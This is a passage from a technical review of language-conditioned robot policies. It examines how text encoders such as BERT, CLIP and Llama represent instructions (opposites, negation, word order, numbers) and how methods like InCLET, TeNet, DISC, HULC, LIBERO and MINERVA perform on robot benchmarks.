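The published version reports gains over its baselines of 13.4% in CLEVR-Robot and 63.2% in FrankaKitchen, where a simulated robot arm operates kitchen appliances. However, TALAR needed 100,000 examples for CLEVR-Robot and 50,000 for FrankaKitchen. Pang and colleagues collected them with a policy they had already trained to reach every goal, so TALAR taught the robot to follow instructions for tasks it could already do.

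### InCLET: imagining the outcome

*InCLET* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does not use these examples. It prompts a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, n times to imagine a scene for the instruction and describe its initial and final states. For an instruction to turn on the bottom burner, one imagined pair starts with the knob off in a quiet kitchen and ends with the knob on, a gentle blue flame and the smell of baking bread.

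They then give the model the instruction L followed by all the pairs, with an arrow between the two states in each pair, and record the final-layer hidden state hᵢ at each arrow:

(h₁, …, hₙ) = M([L, initial₁ → final₁, …, initialₙ → finalₙ])

θ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

Z = Aθ

M is the language model and θ is the average of the hidden states. A is a fixed matrix of random numbers with k rows and d columns, where d is the length of θ and k is much smaller than d. The policy receives Z and learns by reinforcement learning, so the method still needs a simulator and a reward. But it needs no robot data to build the task representation.

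The arrow comes from research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists pairs such as "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", the model's hidden state at the arrow represents the rule linking each pair. Wang and colleagues hope the hidden state at the arrow between "the burner is off" and "the burner is on" will likewise represent the task.

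The instruction has to come before the pairs because the model's hidden states can depend only on earlier text. If the instruction came at the end, the first arrow would follow only a description of a kitchen with everything switched off, which could be the start of almost any task. The hidden state at that arrow could not represent the right task, and averaging would mix that error into θ.

The same constraint limits the effect of the imagined outcomes. The final state in the last pair comes after the last arrow, so it affects none of the hidden states. With only one pair, θ would depend on the instruction and the initial state but not on the imagined outcome. With several pairs, each outcome except the last can influence the arrows after it.

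Averaging is meant to dilute accidental details such as the baking bread. When Wang and colleagues used only the last arrow's hidden state, the vectors for different wordings of a task formed looser groups in a t-SNE plot.

The random projection makes the input small enough for reinforcement learning to handle. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points, so it keeps whatever separation θ has but cannot add any.

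### What InCLET's results show

Wang and colleagues tested InCLET on smaller versions of TALAR's two environments. In FrankaKitchen, they used four tasks with 15 sentences each, ten for training and five for testing. In CLEVR-Robot, they used eight tasks and the same 18 sentence patterns. They compared InCLET with policies that received a one-hot code for each sentence and with policies that received BERT or Llama embeddings of the instruction directly.

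InCLET learned better than all of these in both environments, on both training and test sentences. In the kitchen, the BERT and Llama policies barely improved during training. The one-hot policy did well on the training sentences and much worse on new ones, as it had in the TALAR experiments. Wang and colleagues report learning curves from three random seeds. They also tried Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in the kitchen, and the imagined pairs again did better than direct embeddings.

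The direct Llama policy lacked the random projection as well as the imagined pairs, so comparing it with InCLET doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. In an ablation in the kitchen environment, the success rate was lowest with neither component, and adding either one alone raised it. Results also varied widely between seeds without the projection. Part of InCLET's advantage over ordinary embeddings therefore comes from giving the policy a shorter vector, and BERT embeddings could be shortened the same way.

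The InCLET paper does not compare its method with TALAR, so it is unclear how much performance a designer loses by not collecting data. The tests also provide little evidence about whether imagined outcomes help with the hardest distinctions, such as those between opposite instructions. They should help in principle, since "open the cabinet" leads from closed to open and "close the cabinet" from open to closed. But each of the four kitchen tasks involves a different object (a burner, a kettle, a light or a cabinet), so the policy can tell the tasks apart by the object alone.

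Wang and colleagues expect InCLET to fail on long conditional instructions, such as putting an apple on the table only after an orange is next to the cup, because a description of the start and end of the task doesn't include the order of the steps. InCLET surely has the same problem with instructions like "walk slowly" or "take the long way round", whose initial and final states may be the same as those of the ordinary instruction.

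### What the error bound assumes

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for their method. It bounds how much worse an agent's estimates of future reward are when it learns one estimator for all tasks, compared with the best separate estimator for each. With n now standing for the number of training samples, the bound has the form

error ≤ (c₁/√n) · √( W + c₂ · E[ Tr(M(z)N(z)) ] ) + complexity term

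W limits the size of the estimator's weights, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the largest reward and the discount factor. M(z) averages the probability of visiting each state over all the tasks that the vector z could represent, and N(z) averages the inverse of that probability.

Suppose z is equally likely to mean either of two tasks, and the agent visits some state with probability 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other. The average probability is 0.25 and the average inverse is 6.25, so this state adds their product, 1.56, to the trace. If z identified the task exactly, the state would add 1. An ambiguous vector therefore loosens the bound, at least when the tasks pass through the same states. The complexity term has the opposite effect, since it grows with the range of functions the estimator can represent. One-hot codes have the smallest first term and the largest complexity term, and an agent with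 no instruction has the reverse. Wang and colleagues argue that language falls in between.

The derivation assumes that expected future reward is a linear function of some features of the state and the task vector, that the features and weights have limited size, and that a certain matrix built from the features is diagonal. The larger problem is that the derivation is not specific to InCLET. The first term depends only on whether z identifies the task, so any encoder that never gives two tasks the same vector satisfies it perfectly, even if it places paraphrases far apart. BERT very probably meets this condition. The evidence that InCLET's vectors are better organised is a t-SNE plot in which different wordings of a task lie closer together than they do with BERT or Llama.

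### TeNet: a policy made from a sentence

In the designs so far, every task uses the same policy weights, and the task representation is one of the policy's inputs. Bighashdel and Luck (2026), in *TeNet*, instead generate a separate small policy for each instruction. A frozen Llama-3 8B encodes the description d, a small network g projects the embedding, and a hypernetwork h outputs the policy's weights:

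θ_π = h( g( f(d) ) )

Here θ_π means the policy's weights, not the averaged hidden state in InCLET. The policy has about 40,000 weights and takes only the robot's positions and velocities as input. Training compares its actions with an expert's and backpropagates the error through the policy into h and g.

The large model runs only once per instruction, so the policy can choose 9,300 actions a second. The main baseline, Prompt-DT, chooses 557 a second with a million weights. Prompt-DT is a Decision Transformer that identifies its task from a short expert trajectory, which the user has to supply at test time.

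The direct version of TeNet learns from imitation alone. Two grounded versions also use a trajectory encoder during training, to pull the description's vector z_d towards the vector z_ξ of a matching trajectory. One minimises the mean squared error:

L = E[ ‖z_d − z_ξ‖² ]

Like BC-Z's regression loss, this loss has no term that separates different tasks, so only the imitation loss keeps similar descriptions apart. Bighashdel and Luck warn that such descriptions can collapse together as a result.

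The other grounded version adds a contrastive term between descriptions to the text-trajectory contrastive loss that T2DA also uses. The added term matches each description with itself, and this similarity is always 1, so training can reduce the term only by making each description less similar to the others. This helps when descriptions differ by a single number, but it also pushes apart paraphrases of the same task, as the ordinary contrastive loss does.

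The value of grounding depended on whether the test tasks were new. Bighashdel and Luck tested unseen tasks in three settings: a simulated cheetah running at a given speed, an ant walking in a given direction, and an arm placing an object at a given position. Direct TeNet did worse than Prompt-DT in all three. Both kinds of grounding improved TeNet in every setting, and contrastive grounding generally helped more than grounding with mean squared error. With contrastive grounding, TeNet did better than Prompt-DT on the ant, matched it on the cheetah and did slightly worse on the arm.

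On the arm, TeNet's success on unseen positions rose from 80% with 50 tasks to 99% with 1,600, with a tenth of the tasks held out each time. Bighashdel and Luck acknowledge that adding tasks also makes the test easier, because the training positions are closer together.

On MT10 and MT50, sets of 10 and 50 Meta-World tasks in which the policy is tested on the tasks it trained on, even direct TeNet beat Prompt-DT:

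| Method | MT10 | MT50 | Weights in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT, small | 73% | 61% | 1 million |
| Prompt-DT, large | 74% | 58% | 39 million |
| Prompt-DT with a hypernetwork | 99% | 97% | 5 million |
| TeNet | 99% | 98% | 40,000 |

TeNet's higher success rate came from giving each task its own weights, which probably helped because opening a drawer and placing an object have little in common. Language was not the reason, since the hypernetwork in the third row received an expert trajectory instead and did just as well. With text, the user doesn't need an expert trajectory, but on 50 familiar tasks a one-hot code might have worked equally well.

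### TeNet with other wordings

Bighashdel and Luck also used MT10 to test whether TeNet is invariant to wording. They trained it on ten canonical descriptions of each task, called Level 0, then gave it unseen paraphrases at two levels of difficulty. They ran the experiment once with LLaMA as the text encoder and once with BERT.

| Text encoder | Level 0 (canonical) | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
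| LLaMA | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| BERT | 99% | 89% | 82% |

The two encoders did equally well on the canonical descriptions used in the standard test, but on the hardest paraphrases LLaMA's failure rate was 11% and BERT's was 18%. Bighashdel and Luck conclude that richer language models give more stable embeddings when the wording changes. The result fits that conclusion, but the models differ in size, training data and architecture, so it doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

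As with T2DA's returns, the average could hide one task that failed completely. MT10 includes opening and closing both a drawer and a window. A paraphrase that made the policy do the opposite task would be more worrying than one that made the arm clumsy.

The test is still stricter than those of TALAR and InCLET in one respect, because it makes the wording harder in steps. It would be more demanding if training used a single canonical instruction per task, since training on ten descriptions per task already trains the projection to ignore some variation in wording.

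### Asked for one speed, running at another

The other test measures task geometry in behaviour. Bighashdel and Luck gave TeNet commands of the form "Move forward with target velocity X m/s" and plotted the speed the cheetah reached against the commanded speed. They trained on speeds from a grid between 0.075 and 3.0 m/s and held out five of the grid's speeds for testing (0.225, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.025 m/s). They ran each policy 50 times and averaged the speed over the last 20 steps.

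The contrastive version closely followed the commanded speed at all five values, running proportionally faster when the sentence contained a larger number. This is better evidence of geometry than T2DA's t-SNE plots, which show only that the vectors for similar speeds lie near each other. It is also good evidence of behavioural control, because only the number changed between commands.

This test, like T2DA's test on unseen directions, cannot measure how fine the geometry is. The grid points seem to be 0.075 m/s apart, so copying the nearest training speed might cause an error too small to notice on a plot that runs from 0 to 3 m/s. Leaving all speeds between 1 and 2 m/s out of training would have been a much harder test of interpolation.

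Bighashdel and Luck also asked for a speed of 3.5 m/s, which is outside the training range. Both TeNet and Prompt-DT levelled off at about 3 m/s. They attribute this to the physical limits of the cheetah, but that is unlikely, because reinforcement learning agents have for years run several times faster in the standard version of this simulation. A simpler explanation is that 3.0 m/s was the fastest speed in the demonstrations, and neither method could extrapolate beyond it.

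### DISC: generated weights for a robot with cameras

TeNet's policies receive exact positions from the simulator. *DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to policies that use camera images. A frozen T5-small encodes the instruction, and a hypernetwork generates about 740,000 weights for a small network that turns visual features and the arm's position into actions.

These weights depend on one another, so a hypernetwork that outputs them all in one pass tends to produce a clumsy policy. DISC first generates a rough set and then corrects it over several steps:

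θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + Δθ⁽ᵗ⁾

A learned network computes each correction from the current weights and the instruction. It is structured like gradient descent, with one part estimating the policy's activations and another estimating how the weights should change, but it uses no demonstrations and computes no real gradients. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks, the success rate was 78.2% with the rough weights without corrections and 94.3% with the full method. The method generates the weights once per instruction, in about 16 milliseconds.

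The best comparable policy that takes language as an ordinary input, OTTER, scored 86.6%. Two large pretrained VLAs, π₀ and π₀.₅, scored 91.6% and 95.7% after fine-tuning. In two kitchen scenes, the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a frying pan on it. DISC succeeded 92% and 96% of the time, while π₀.₅ succeeded 30% and 60% of the time. In an example from Ren and colleagues, π₀.₅ placed the pan without turning on the stove, which is correct for a different task in the same scene.

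Ren and colleagues argue that DISC's design rules out such shortcuts because the policy never receives the instruction and can only learn about the task through its weights. But the hypernetwork could learn to output nearly the same weights for every instruction, and the policy would then choose actions from the camera image alone. The image encoder is also shared across tasks rather than generated by the hypernetwork. Training data in which the same scene calls for different actions under different instructions is what prevents the shortcut.

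Ren and colleagues tested DISC on a real robot that had to put one of three fruits into one of three containers. All six objects were always on the table, so the scene did not reveal the task. DISC succeeded in 86% of trials, and a version of Octo trained on the same data succeeded in 79%. A robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right combination about one time in nine, so both policies were clearly following it. Octo often reached the correct place with the gripper at the wrong angle. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that Octo relied on the scene, but it looks more like a problem of motor precision.

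They also retrained each method with 50 paraphrases per task and tested it on ten new ones:

| Method | LIBERO-90, original wording | LIBERO-90, new paraphrases | Meta-World, original wording | Meta-World, new paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | 94.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Octo | 84.7% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| HyperZero, a simpler hypernetwork | 69.1% | 66.4% | 56.8% | 79.2% |

DISC seems to be a better policy overall, but not especially resistant to rewording. It had the highest success rate on the new paraphrases, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that generating weights makes a policy respond to meaning rather than particular words. But on LIBERO-90, DISC lost 8.9 points when the wording changed and Octo lost 4.1, which halved DISC's lead. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from separately trained policies, and HyperZero even improved by 22 points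 on Meta-World.

Generating weights from text also doesn't give the robot new skills. On four sets of LIBERO tasks absent from training, the weights DISC generated from the instruction alone succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time. But they were a good starting point for further training. On LIBERO-Goal, one demonstration per task and 50 training steps raised DISC's success rate from 1.5% to 38.5%. HyperZero also reached 38.5%, starting from 0%, and Octo reached 10.5%.

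## Opposites, negation, word order and numbers: what the encoders preserve

Replacing "open" with "close", adding "not", or swapping two nouns can reverse the task an instruction describes. A policy cannot distinguish two instructions if its text encoder maps them to the same vector, but it may still be able to if the vectors are only close.

### Distance and recoverability

Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, but a high value does not prove that the encoder has lost the distinction. Take two invented vectors of length 1:

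"open the drawer" = (0.99875, 0.05)

"close the drawer" = (0.99875, −0.05)

Suppose an encoder maps "open" to (1, 0.05) and "close" to (1, −0.05). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995 and lie 0.1 apart. A trained layer that ignores the first number and multiplies the second by 20 will output +1 for "open" and −1 for "close", which is enough to make an arm pull or push.

This works only if rewording the instruction barely changes the second number, which the similarity of a single pair does not show.

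A probe is a better test. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a small classifier to tell "open" from "close" using only the vectors, and test it on new sentences. The sentences need to be new because a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can usually fit any labels. If the probe succeeds, the distinction is recoverable from the vectors. Failure is weaker evidence, because a larger network might have succeeded.

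Which of the two measures matters depends on the system. Hamm replaced image vectors with sentence vectors without further training, so the policy depended on the distances CLIP already provided. Recoverability matters more for most policies because they have a trained layer after the encoder.

### Opposites

A policy might confuse "push the blue cube slowly" with "pull the blue cube slowly". Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning*, thought BERT might even give "push the blue object" and "push the red object" nearly the same embedding, because it had learned only from text. They therefore fine-tuned BERT along with the rest of their system, PVAE-BERT.

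The system controls a simulated humanoid robot with two cubes in front of it. Each description combines a verb (push, pull or slide), one of six colours and a speed. One loss term pulls a description's vector towards the vector of the matching arm movement and pushes mismatched pairs apart until they differ by a set margin.

After training, the team looked for the directions in which the vectors varied most. The first direction separated "slowly" from "fast", the third separated colours and the sixth separated verbs. The fine-tuned encoder therefore distinguished these opposites, but the team never tried a frozen BERT, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

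TeNet's results suggest that encoders often preserve the difference between opposites. With a frozen BERT, TeNet succeeded 99% of the time on ten tasks that included opening and closing both a drawer and a window. This is not conclusive, because if a drawer starts closed, the policy can infer that it should open it without relying on the text.

### Negation

Suppose a red block and a blue block are on the table. A policy that ignores "not" will pick up the red block when told to "pick up the block that is not red."

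Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested CLIP and several related models on the NegBench benchmark. In one task, the model had to pick the correct caption for an image from four options, and its choice was the caption whose vector was most similar to the image's. Guessing would score 25%. The best of five CLIP models of the same size scored 39%. Larger CLIP models and two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better.

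On one set of photographs, CLIP picked the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. Random guessing would have scored well above 3%, which suggests that the model was ignoring "not". For a photo of a dog, the correct caption might be "This image does not include a cat" and one of the wrong captions "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" would match the photo to the wrong caption because that caption mentions a dog.

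Alhamoud and colleagues also embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences per object and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. CLIP's affirmative and negated sentences overlapped. ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negation, separated the two kinds but put the negated sentences for all objects close to a single point, so "not a dog" was hard to tell from "not a cat". A Sentence Transformer, an encoder of the Sentence-BERT type trained only on text, produced the best arrangement, with vectors that varied in one direction with the object and in another with negation.

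These tests count against comparing CLIP's text and image vectors directly. They are less conclusive about a policy with trained layers, because the plot shows only the two directions of greatest variation, and "not" could have a small, consistent effect in another direction that those layers could learn to use. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of captions with negation raised its best score from 39% to 54%, but fine-tuning changed the encoder itself, so the result does not show what a layer on top of the original could have recovered. A policy may also handle negation better if it receives CLIP's individual token vectors instead of the pooled vector, because it then gets a separate vector for "not".

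Negation also causes trouble for models that process an image and a question together, the kind that VLAs build on. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions, and they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. As model size increased, performance first got worse and then improved. A robot that needs a small model to react quickly could therefore be at a disadvantage.

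### Word order

"Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl" contain the same words. Word order doesn't affect an average, so an encoder that averages context-free word vectors, such as GloVe's, gives both sentences the same vector, and no later layer could recover the difference. A transformer also receives each token's position, so its vectors for the two sentences will normally differ, but perhaps not by much.

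In 2022, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues reported that models like CLIP often behave like "bags of words", responding more to which words are present than to how they combine. They proposed NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to be more sensitive to how words combine.

NegBench later tested captions such as "flowers but not cats" and "cats but not flowers", which also share all their words. CLIP's vectors for these captions were close together. NegCLIP separated them better but scored only 29% on the four-way caption test, ten points below CLIP's best result. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that NegCLIP's text vectors may contain the distinction but no longer line up well with its image vectors. If so, a policy with a trained layer could do better with NegCLIP than the caption test implies.

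Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, tested how much word order matters to two VLAs, π₀ and π₀.₅. They fine-tuned both on LIBERO with normal instructions and then altered the instructions at test time. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not show which of the ten tasks to do:

| Instruction | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
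| Original | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Same words in random order | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Each word masked with 20% probability | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| Each word masked with 40% probability | 33.0% | 67.6% |
| Irrelevant clause added | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Clause about another object added | 42.4% | 68.6% |
| Blank | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Both models clearly needed the instruction, but shuffling its words lowered their scores by only two to four points. Removing words lowered them far more. π₀.₅ also performed well with an irrelevant opening such as "Once you've got a steady hold", but its score fell almost 29 points when the added clause mentioned something from another task, as in "Regardless of the drawers being open or closed". A policy that chose its task mainly by which familiar words were present would behave this way. The results also fit a conjecture by LIBERO's creators that sentence embeddings work as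 bags of words in LIBERO.

The experiment leaves open whether the models can use word order. "Put the bowl on the plate" is one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, but "put the plate on the bowl" is not, so a policy can ignore the order without doing the wrong task. Word order may have affected π₀ on LIBERO-Spatial, where the instructions identify a bowl by its location. Shuffling lowered its success rate from 96.8% to 83.0%, while π₀.₅ was unaffected. A stricter test would train a policy on both bowl-and-plate tasks in the same scene and then swap the nouns.

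### Numbers

A policy may also have to distinguish "run at 1.2 metres per second" from "run at 1.8 metres per second". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the correct answer gave a ratio of 220 and the wrong one gave 180. A model was right if the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong one's.

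Accuracy averaged 54% across models and number formats, where guessing would score 50%. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller encoders such as RoBERTa and MiniLM averaged 51%. By format, accuracy averaged about 62% for numbers like 0.8, 51.5% for numbers like 8.3 (the same format as the speeds above), and 50% for four-digit whole numbers. Deng and colleagues suggest that one cause is tokenisation, which can break a number such as "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100". But spelling the numbers out as words helped only slightly.

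The test is a poor measure of whether the embeddings preserve numbers. Both 220 and 180 are 20 away from 200, so an encoder whose distances matched the numbers perfectly could do no better than chance on this question. To answer correctly, the encoder also has to shift the question's vector towards larger numbers because of the word "above". A robot policy only needs the vector to change in a regular way as the number changes.

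Deng and colleagues also embedded 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, each with a different whole number from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had a cosine similarity close to 1, while the numbers embedded alone were less similar to each other. They conclude that the surrounding words take up most of the embedding's capacity. But 499 and 500 ought to have similar vectors, which is desirable for a speed command. It would have been more useful to report whether the similarity fell steadily as the difference between the numbers grew.

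They trained a linear probe to read the number from the vector, which should have measured recoverability. But they scored it with a version of R² that corrects for the number of dimensions, and every score they report is above 1, the normal maximum. This happens when there are more dimensions than test sentences, and a worse fit then gets a higher score. Their finding that numbers are easier to read from the smaller encoders is therefore unreliable.

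Agents provide better evidence that a trained layer can recover numbers. The instructions for T2DA's ant differed only in a number, yet it got 82% of its full return with a frozen, unaligned encoder. TeNet's cheetah closely followed the speeds in its commands. However, each test used only one sentence template.

### Colours and shapes in a trained agent

In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) compared several task inputs for an agent that had to find an object, such as a "red sphere", among four objects in a simulated room. The agent trained on 20 of the 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes. The team measured how many episodes it needed to earn an average reward of 9, where reaching the right object was worth 10.

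| Task input | 20 training combinations | 5 new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot codes for colour and shape | 67,000 | 95,000 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 116,000 | 186,000 |
| Frozen BERT | 109,000 | not reached in 200,000 |
| Frozen CLIP | 56,000 | 73,000 |

The one-hot codes are a stronger baseline here than in most experiments because the agent received separate codes for colour and shape, so a new combination only paired codes it had already seen. CLIP still did better. Its vectors were neatly arranged by colour and shape, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its training on captioned images.

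BERT's vectors still overlapped in a two-dimensional plot after passing through the agent's trained layer. The agent had nonetheless mastered the training combinations, so the overlap had not prevented the policy from telling them apart. The overlap may have mattered more for new combinations, but the BERT agent still reached an average reward of 8.5 on those, so it narrowly missed the threshold rather than failing to understand them. Lin and colleagues blame BERT's lack of visual training. Another possible reason is that BERT's unmodified sentence vectors capture similarity poorly, as Reimers and Gurevych found. Testing a Sentence-BERT encoder would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

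The CLIP agent also earned an average of 6.9 when the instructions named five new colours, such as "cyan" and "purple". This is surprising, because its image network had trained from scratch on other colours. CLIP may place "orange" between "red" and "yellow", much as pixel values do, which would let the agent interpolate. But the shape word was familiar and would sometimes have been enough to identify the target. The team also did not test the other encoders on the new colours.

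### Overlapping clusters in DAIL

In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how an agent's task representations changed when only the training method changed. Their agents moved around a grid of rooms, following instructions to go to, open, pick up or move objects. All used the same frozen CLIP text encoder with one trained layer on top. The baseline was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard way of learning from recorded trajectories. DAIL adds contrastive alignment between instructions and trajectories, and predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average.

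The team measured how well the instructions grouped by action, object and colour with the silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones.

| Method | Silhouette score, training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | −0.030 | 72.6% |
| CQL with reward distributions | 0.024 | 75.1% |
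| CQL with contrastive alignment | 0.110 | 77.3% |
| DAIL (both) | 0.127 | 81.7% |

Every method received the same vectors from the frozen encoder, and a trained layer cannot add information about the instruction that its input lacks. CLIP's output must therefore already contain the distinctions that appeared clearly with DAIL and much less clearly with CQL.

In CQL's plot, instructions to open a door overlapped with instructions to go to one. Yet CQL succeeded on 98.8% of new "open" tasks, and DAIL on 99.0%. The overlap may have been harmless because an agent has to go to a door before opening it, so it could open the door in both cases and still succeed. DAIL's advantage was much larger on tasks where a similar mistake would hurt performance, raising success from 71.9% to 87.6% at picking up objects and from 27.6% to 49.1% at putting one object next to another.

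A smaller experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that distinct representations alone do not ensure good performance. They replaced the sentences with numbered labels, each randomly assigned to one of ten goals, so many labels could refer to the same goal. CQL did well with fewer than 16 labels and much worse as the number rose to 512. The agent had to learn each label almost from scratch, and at 512 labels it had only two recorded trajectories for each. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem.

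## LIBERO and DEM: changing the language input while the policy stays the same

Text encoders differ in how well their vectors distinguish opposites, numbers and word orders, but a policy's trained layers may compensate for a poor encoder, and some tasks may not need those distinctions. Researchers can test whether the encoder affects performance by keeping the policy, demonstrations and tasks the same and changing only the language input. Since 2022, several teams have swapped one text encoder for another, replaced the encoder with a task label, or removed the instruction.

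### HULC and sentence similarity

In *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) tested seven text encoders in HULC, a policy that learns from play data much as Lynch and Sermanet's does. They used the CALVIN benchmark, in which a simulated arm works at a desk with coloured blocks, a sliding door and buttons. In each of the 1,000 test runs, the arm starts from a neutral pose and receives up to five instructions in a row, each given only after it has completed the previous one.

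BERT, MPNet and DistilRoBERTa were trained mainly to fill in hidden words. The team also tried versions of MPNet and DistilRoBERTa with extra training to place sentences with similar meanings close together, as in Sentence-BERT. HULC's default encoder was MiniLM, a small model trained on paraphrases. All the encoders were frozen. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Text encoder | Tuned for sentence similarity | First instruction completed | All five completed | Average number completed |
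|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | yes | 82.7% | 28.3% | 2.64 |
| DistilRoBERTa | yes | 78.1% | 27.5% | 2.50 |
| DistilRoBERTa | no | 77.8% | 17.8% | 2.21 |
| MPNet | yes | 77.4% | 20.2% | 2.24 |
| MPNet | no | 71.5% | 15.5% | 1.92 |
| BERT | no | 77.5% | 14.9% | 2.03 |
| CLIP, with CLIP's image encoder | no | 81.4% | 23.2% | 2.42 |

Comparing the tuned and untuned versions of the same model gives the cleanest evidence. Tuning added 0.32 completed instructions with MPNet and 0.29 with DistilRoBERTa, and the spread between training runs was below 0.1. MiniLM did best even though its vectors have half as many dimensions as BERT's, but the team had built the rest of HULC around it, which may have given it an advantage. The CLIP version also changed the image encoder, so its result is weak evidence about the text embeddings.

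Tuning DistilRoBERTa made almost no difference to success on the first instruction but helped later in the run. Policies that reached the fifth instruction completed it 76% of the time with the tuned version and 63% with the original. This may be because the arm starts in the neutral pose only for the first instruction. After that, it starts wherever the last task left it, and its position may suggest the wrong task. Mees and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave HULC readings of the arm's position. Success on the first instruction barely changed, but the average number of instructions completed fell from 2.64 to 2.20. They concluded that the policy was relying too much on where the arm started.

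Mees and colleagues also tested losses that tie instructions to video, while keeping MiniLM frozen. The average was 2.64 with HULC's contrastive loss, 2.45 with a regression loss like BC-Z's, and 2.29 with no such loss. Contrastive alignment therefore raised the average about as much as tuning the encoder for sentence similarity did. They thought the coloured blocks were a particular problem, because their instructions may differ only in a colour word, and an encoder trained on text alone may not represent that difference well. They expected fine-tuning the encoder on the robot's actions to help, but did not try it.

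### "Task 5" in LIBERO

A year later, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIBERO* that the choice of encoder made no significant difference. They created the LIBERO benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a policy learns tasks one after another and may forget the earlier ones. They compared the encoders on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten multi-step tasks, using a policy that kept training on some demonstrations of earlier tasks.

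BERT, CLIP and GPT-2 each encoded the real instructions. In a fourth version, BERT encoded only a string such as "Task 5".

| Language input | Success while learning each new task | Later drop in success on earlier tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction through BERT | 48% | 32 points | 32% |
| Instruction through CLIP | 52% | 34 points | 35% |
| Instruction through GPT-2 | 46% | 34 points | 30% |
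| "Task 5" through BERT | 50% | 37 points | 33% |

The gap between CLIP and GPT-2 looks large given standard errors of about one point, so three runs per version may have been too few to detect a small difference between encoders. The comparison between the two BERT versions is more striking, because replacing the task description with an arbitrary number did not measurably reduce performance.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the test used the same sentences as training. If a policy is trained and tested on the same ten sentences, the text encoder affects the result only through ten vectors. As long as those vectors are far enough apart, the trained layers can link each one to its own behaviour. The result doesn't depend on where the encoder would have put an eleventh sentence, or on whether it puts "open the drawer" near "pull the drawer open", so the test doesn't measure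 invariance to wording.

Real instructions did not raise the policy's success while it was learning new tasks. It scored 48% with them and 50% with task numbers. Meaningful embeddings could have helped here, because a policy that has already learned to put one mug on a plate might learn faster when given a similar instruction for another mug. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sentence embeddings acted as bags of words that only distinguished the tasks, and call for encoders that make better use of what the descriptions mean.

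A good encoder may have helped HULC's policy more because people had labelled its data in their own words. When a task has several wordings, an encoder that already groups paraphrases leaves the policy less to learn from the labelled 1% of the play data.

### MINERVA: forty labels and no text encoder

In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) looked for the smallest policy that could still do well on LIBERO. They dropped the text encoder and used a table of 40 learned vectors as task labels, one for each task in the four standard suites. This is equivalent to a one-hot code followed by a trained linear layer.

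A policy with 540,000 parameters succeeded in 95.05% of 2,000 trials. A version with 990,000 parameters reached 96.75% in the best of three training runs and 94.60% in the worst. LeRobot's developers reported 97.5% over 400 trials for π₀.₅, a VLA with about four billion parameters. On these tasks, a large pretrained model that processes the instruction can therefore gain at most a few points over a small policy that receives a task number.

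Sendai and colleagues then checked whether the policy was using the numbers. Without retraining it, they gave every task the number of another task in the same suite, and success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. When they gave all ten tasks in a suite the number of its first task, success was 10.0% on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal and 8.8% on LIBERO-Long, as one would expect if the robot always did the first task. The only exception was LIBERO-Object, where the objects help to show which task is wanted and the policy still succeeded 22% to 36% of the time with wrong numbers. The task numbers therefore gave strong control over the policy's behaviour without any language.

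The team also trained the larger version on LIBERO-90, whose 90 tasks have only 74 different instructions. Tasks with the same instruction received the same number, as any text encoder would give them the same vector. The policy succeeded in 94.6% of all trials and in 93.6% of those on tasks that shared a number, so the scene usually provided enough information to select the right task.

Like a one-hot code, MINERVA's task numbers cannot specify a new task, and even for a known task, someone has to convert the user's words into the right number. Rephrased instructions did not reduce MINERVA's performance on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the LIBERO tasks, because the team had mapped each instruction to the original task's number.

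### Tasks that need no instruction

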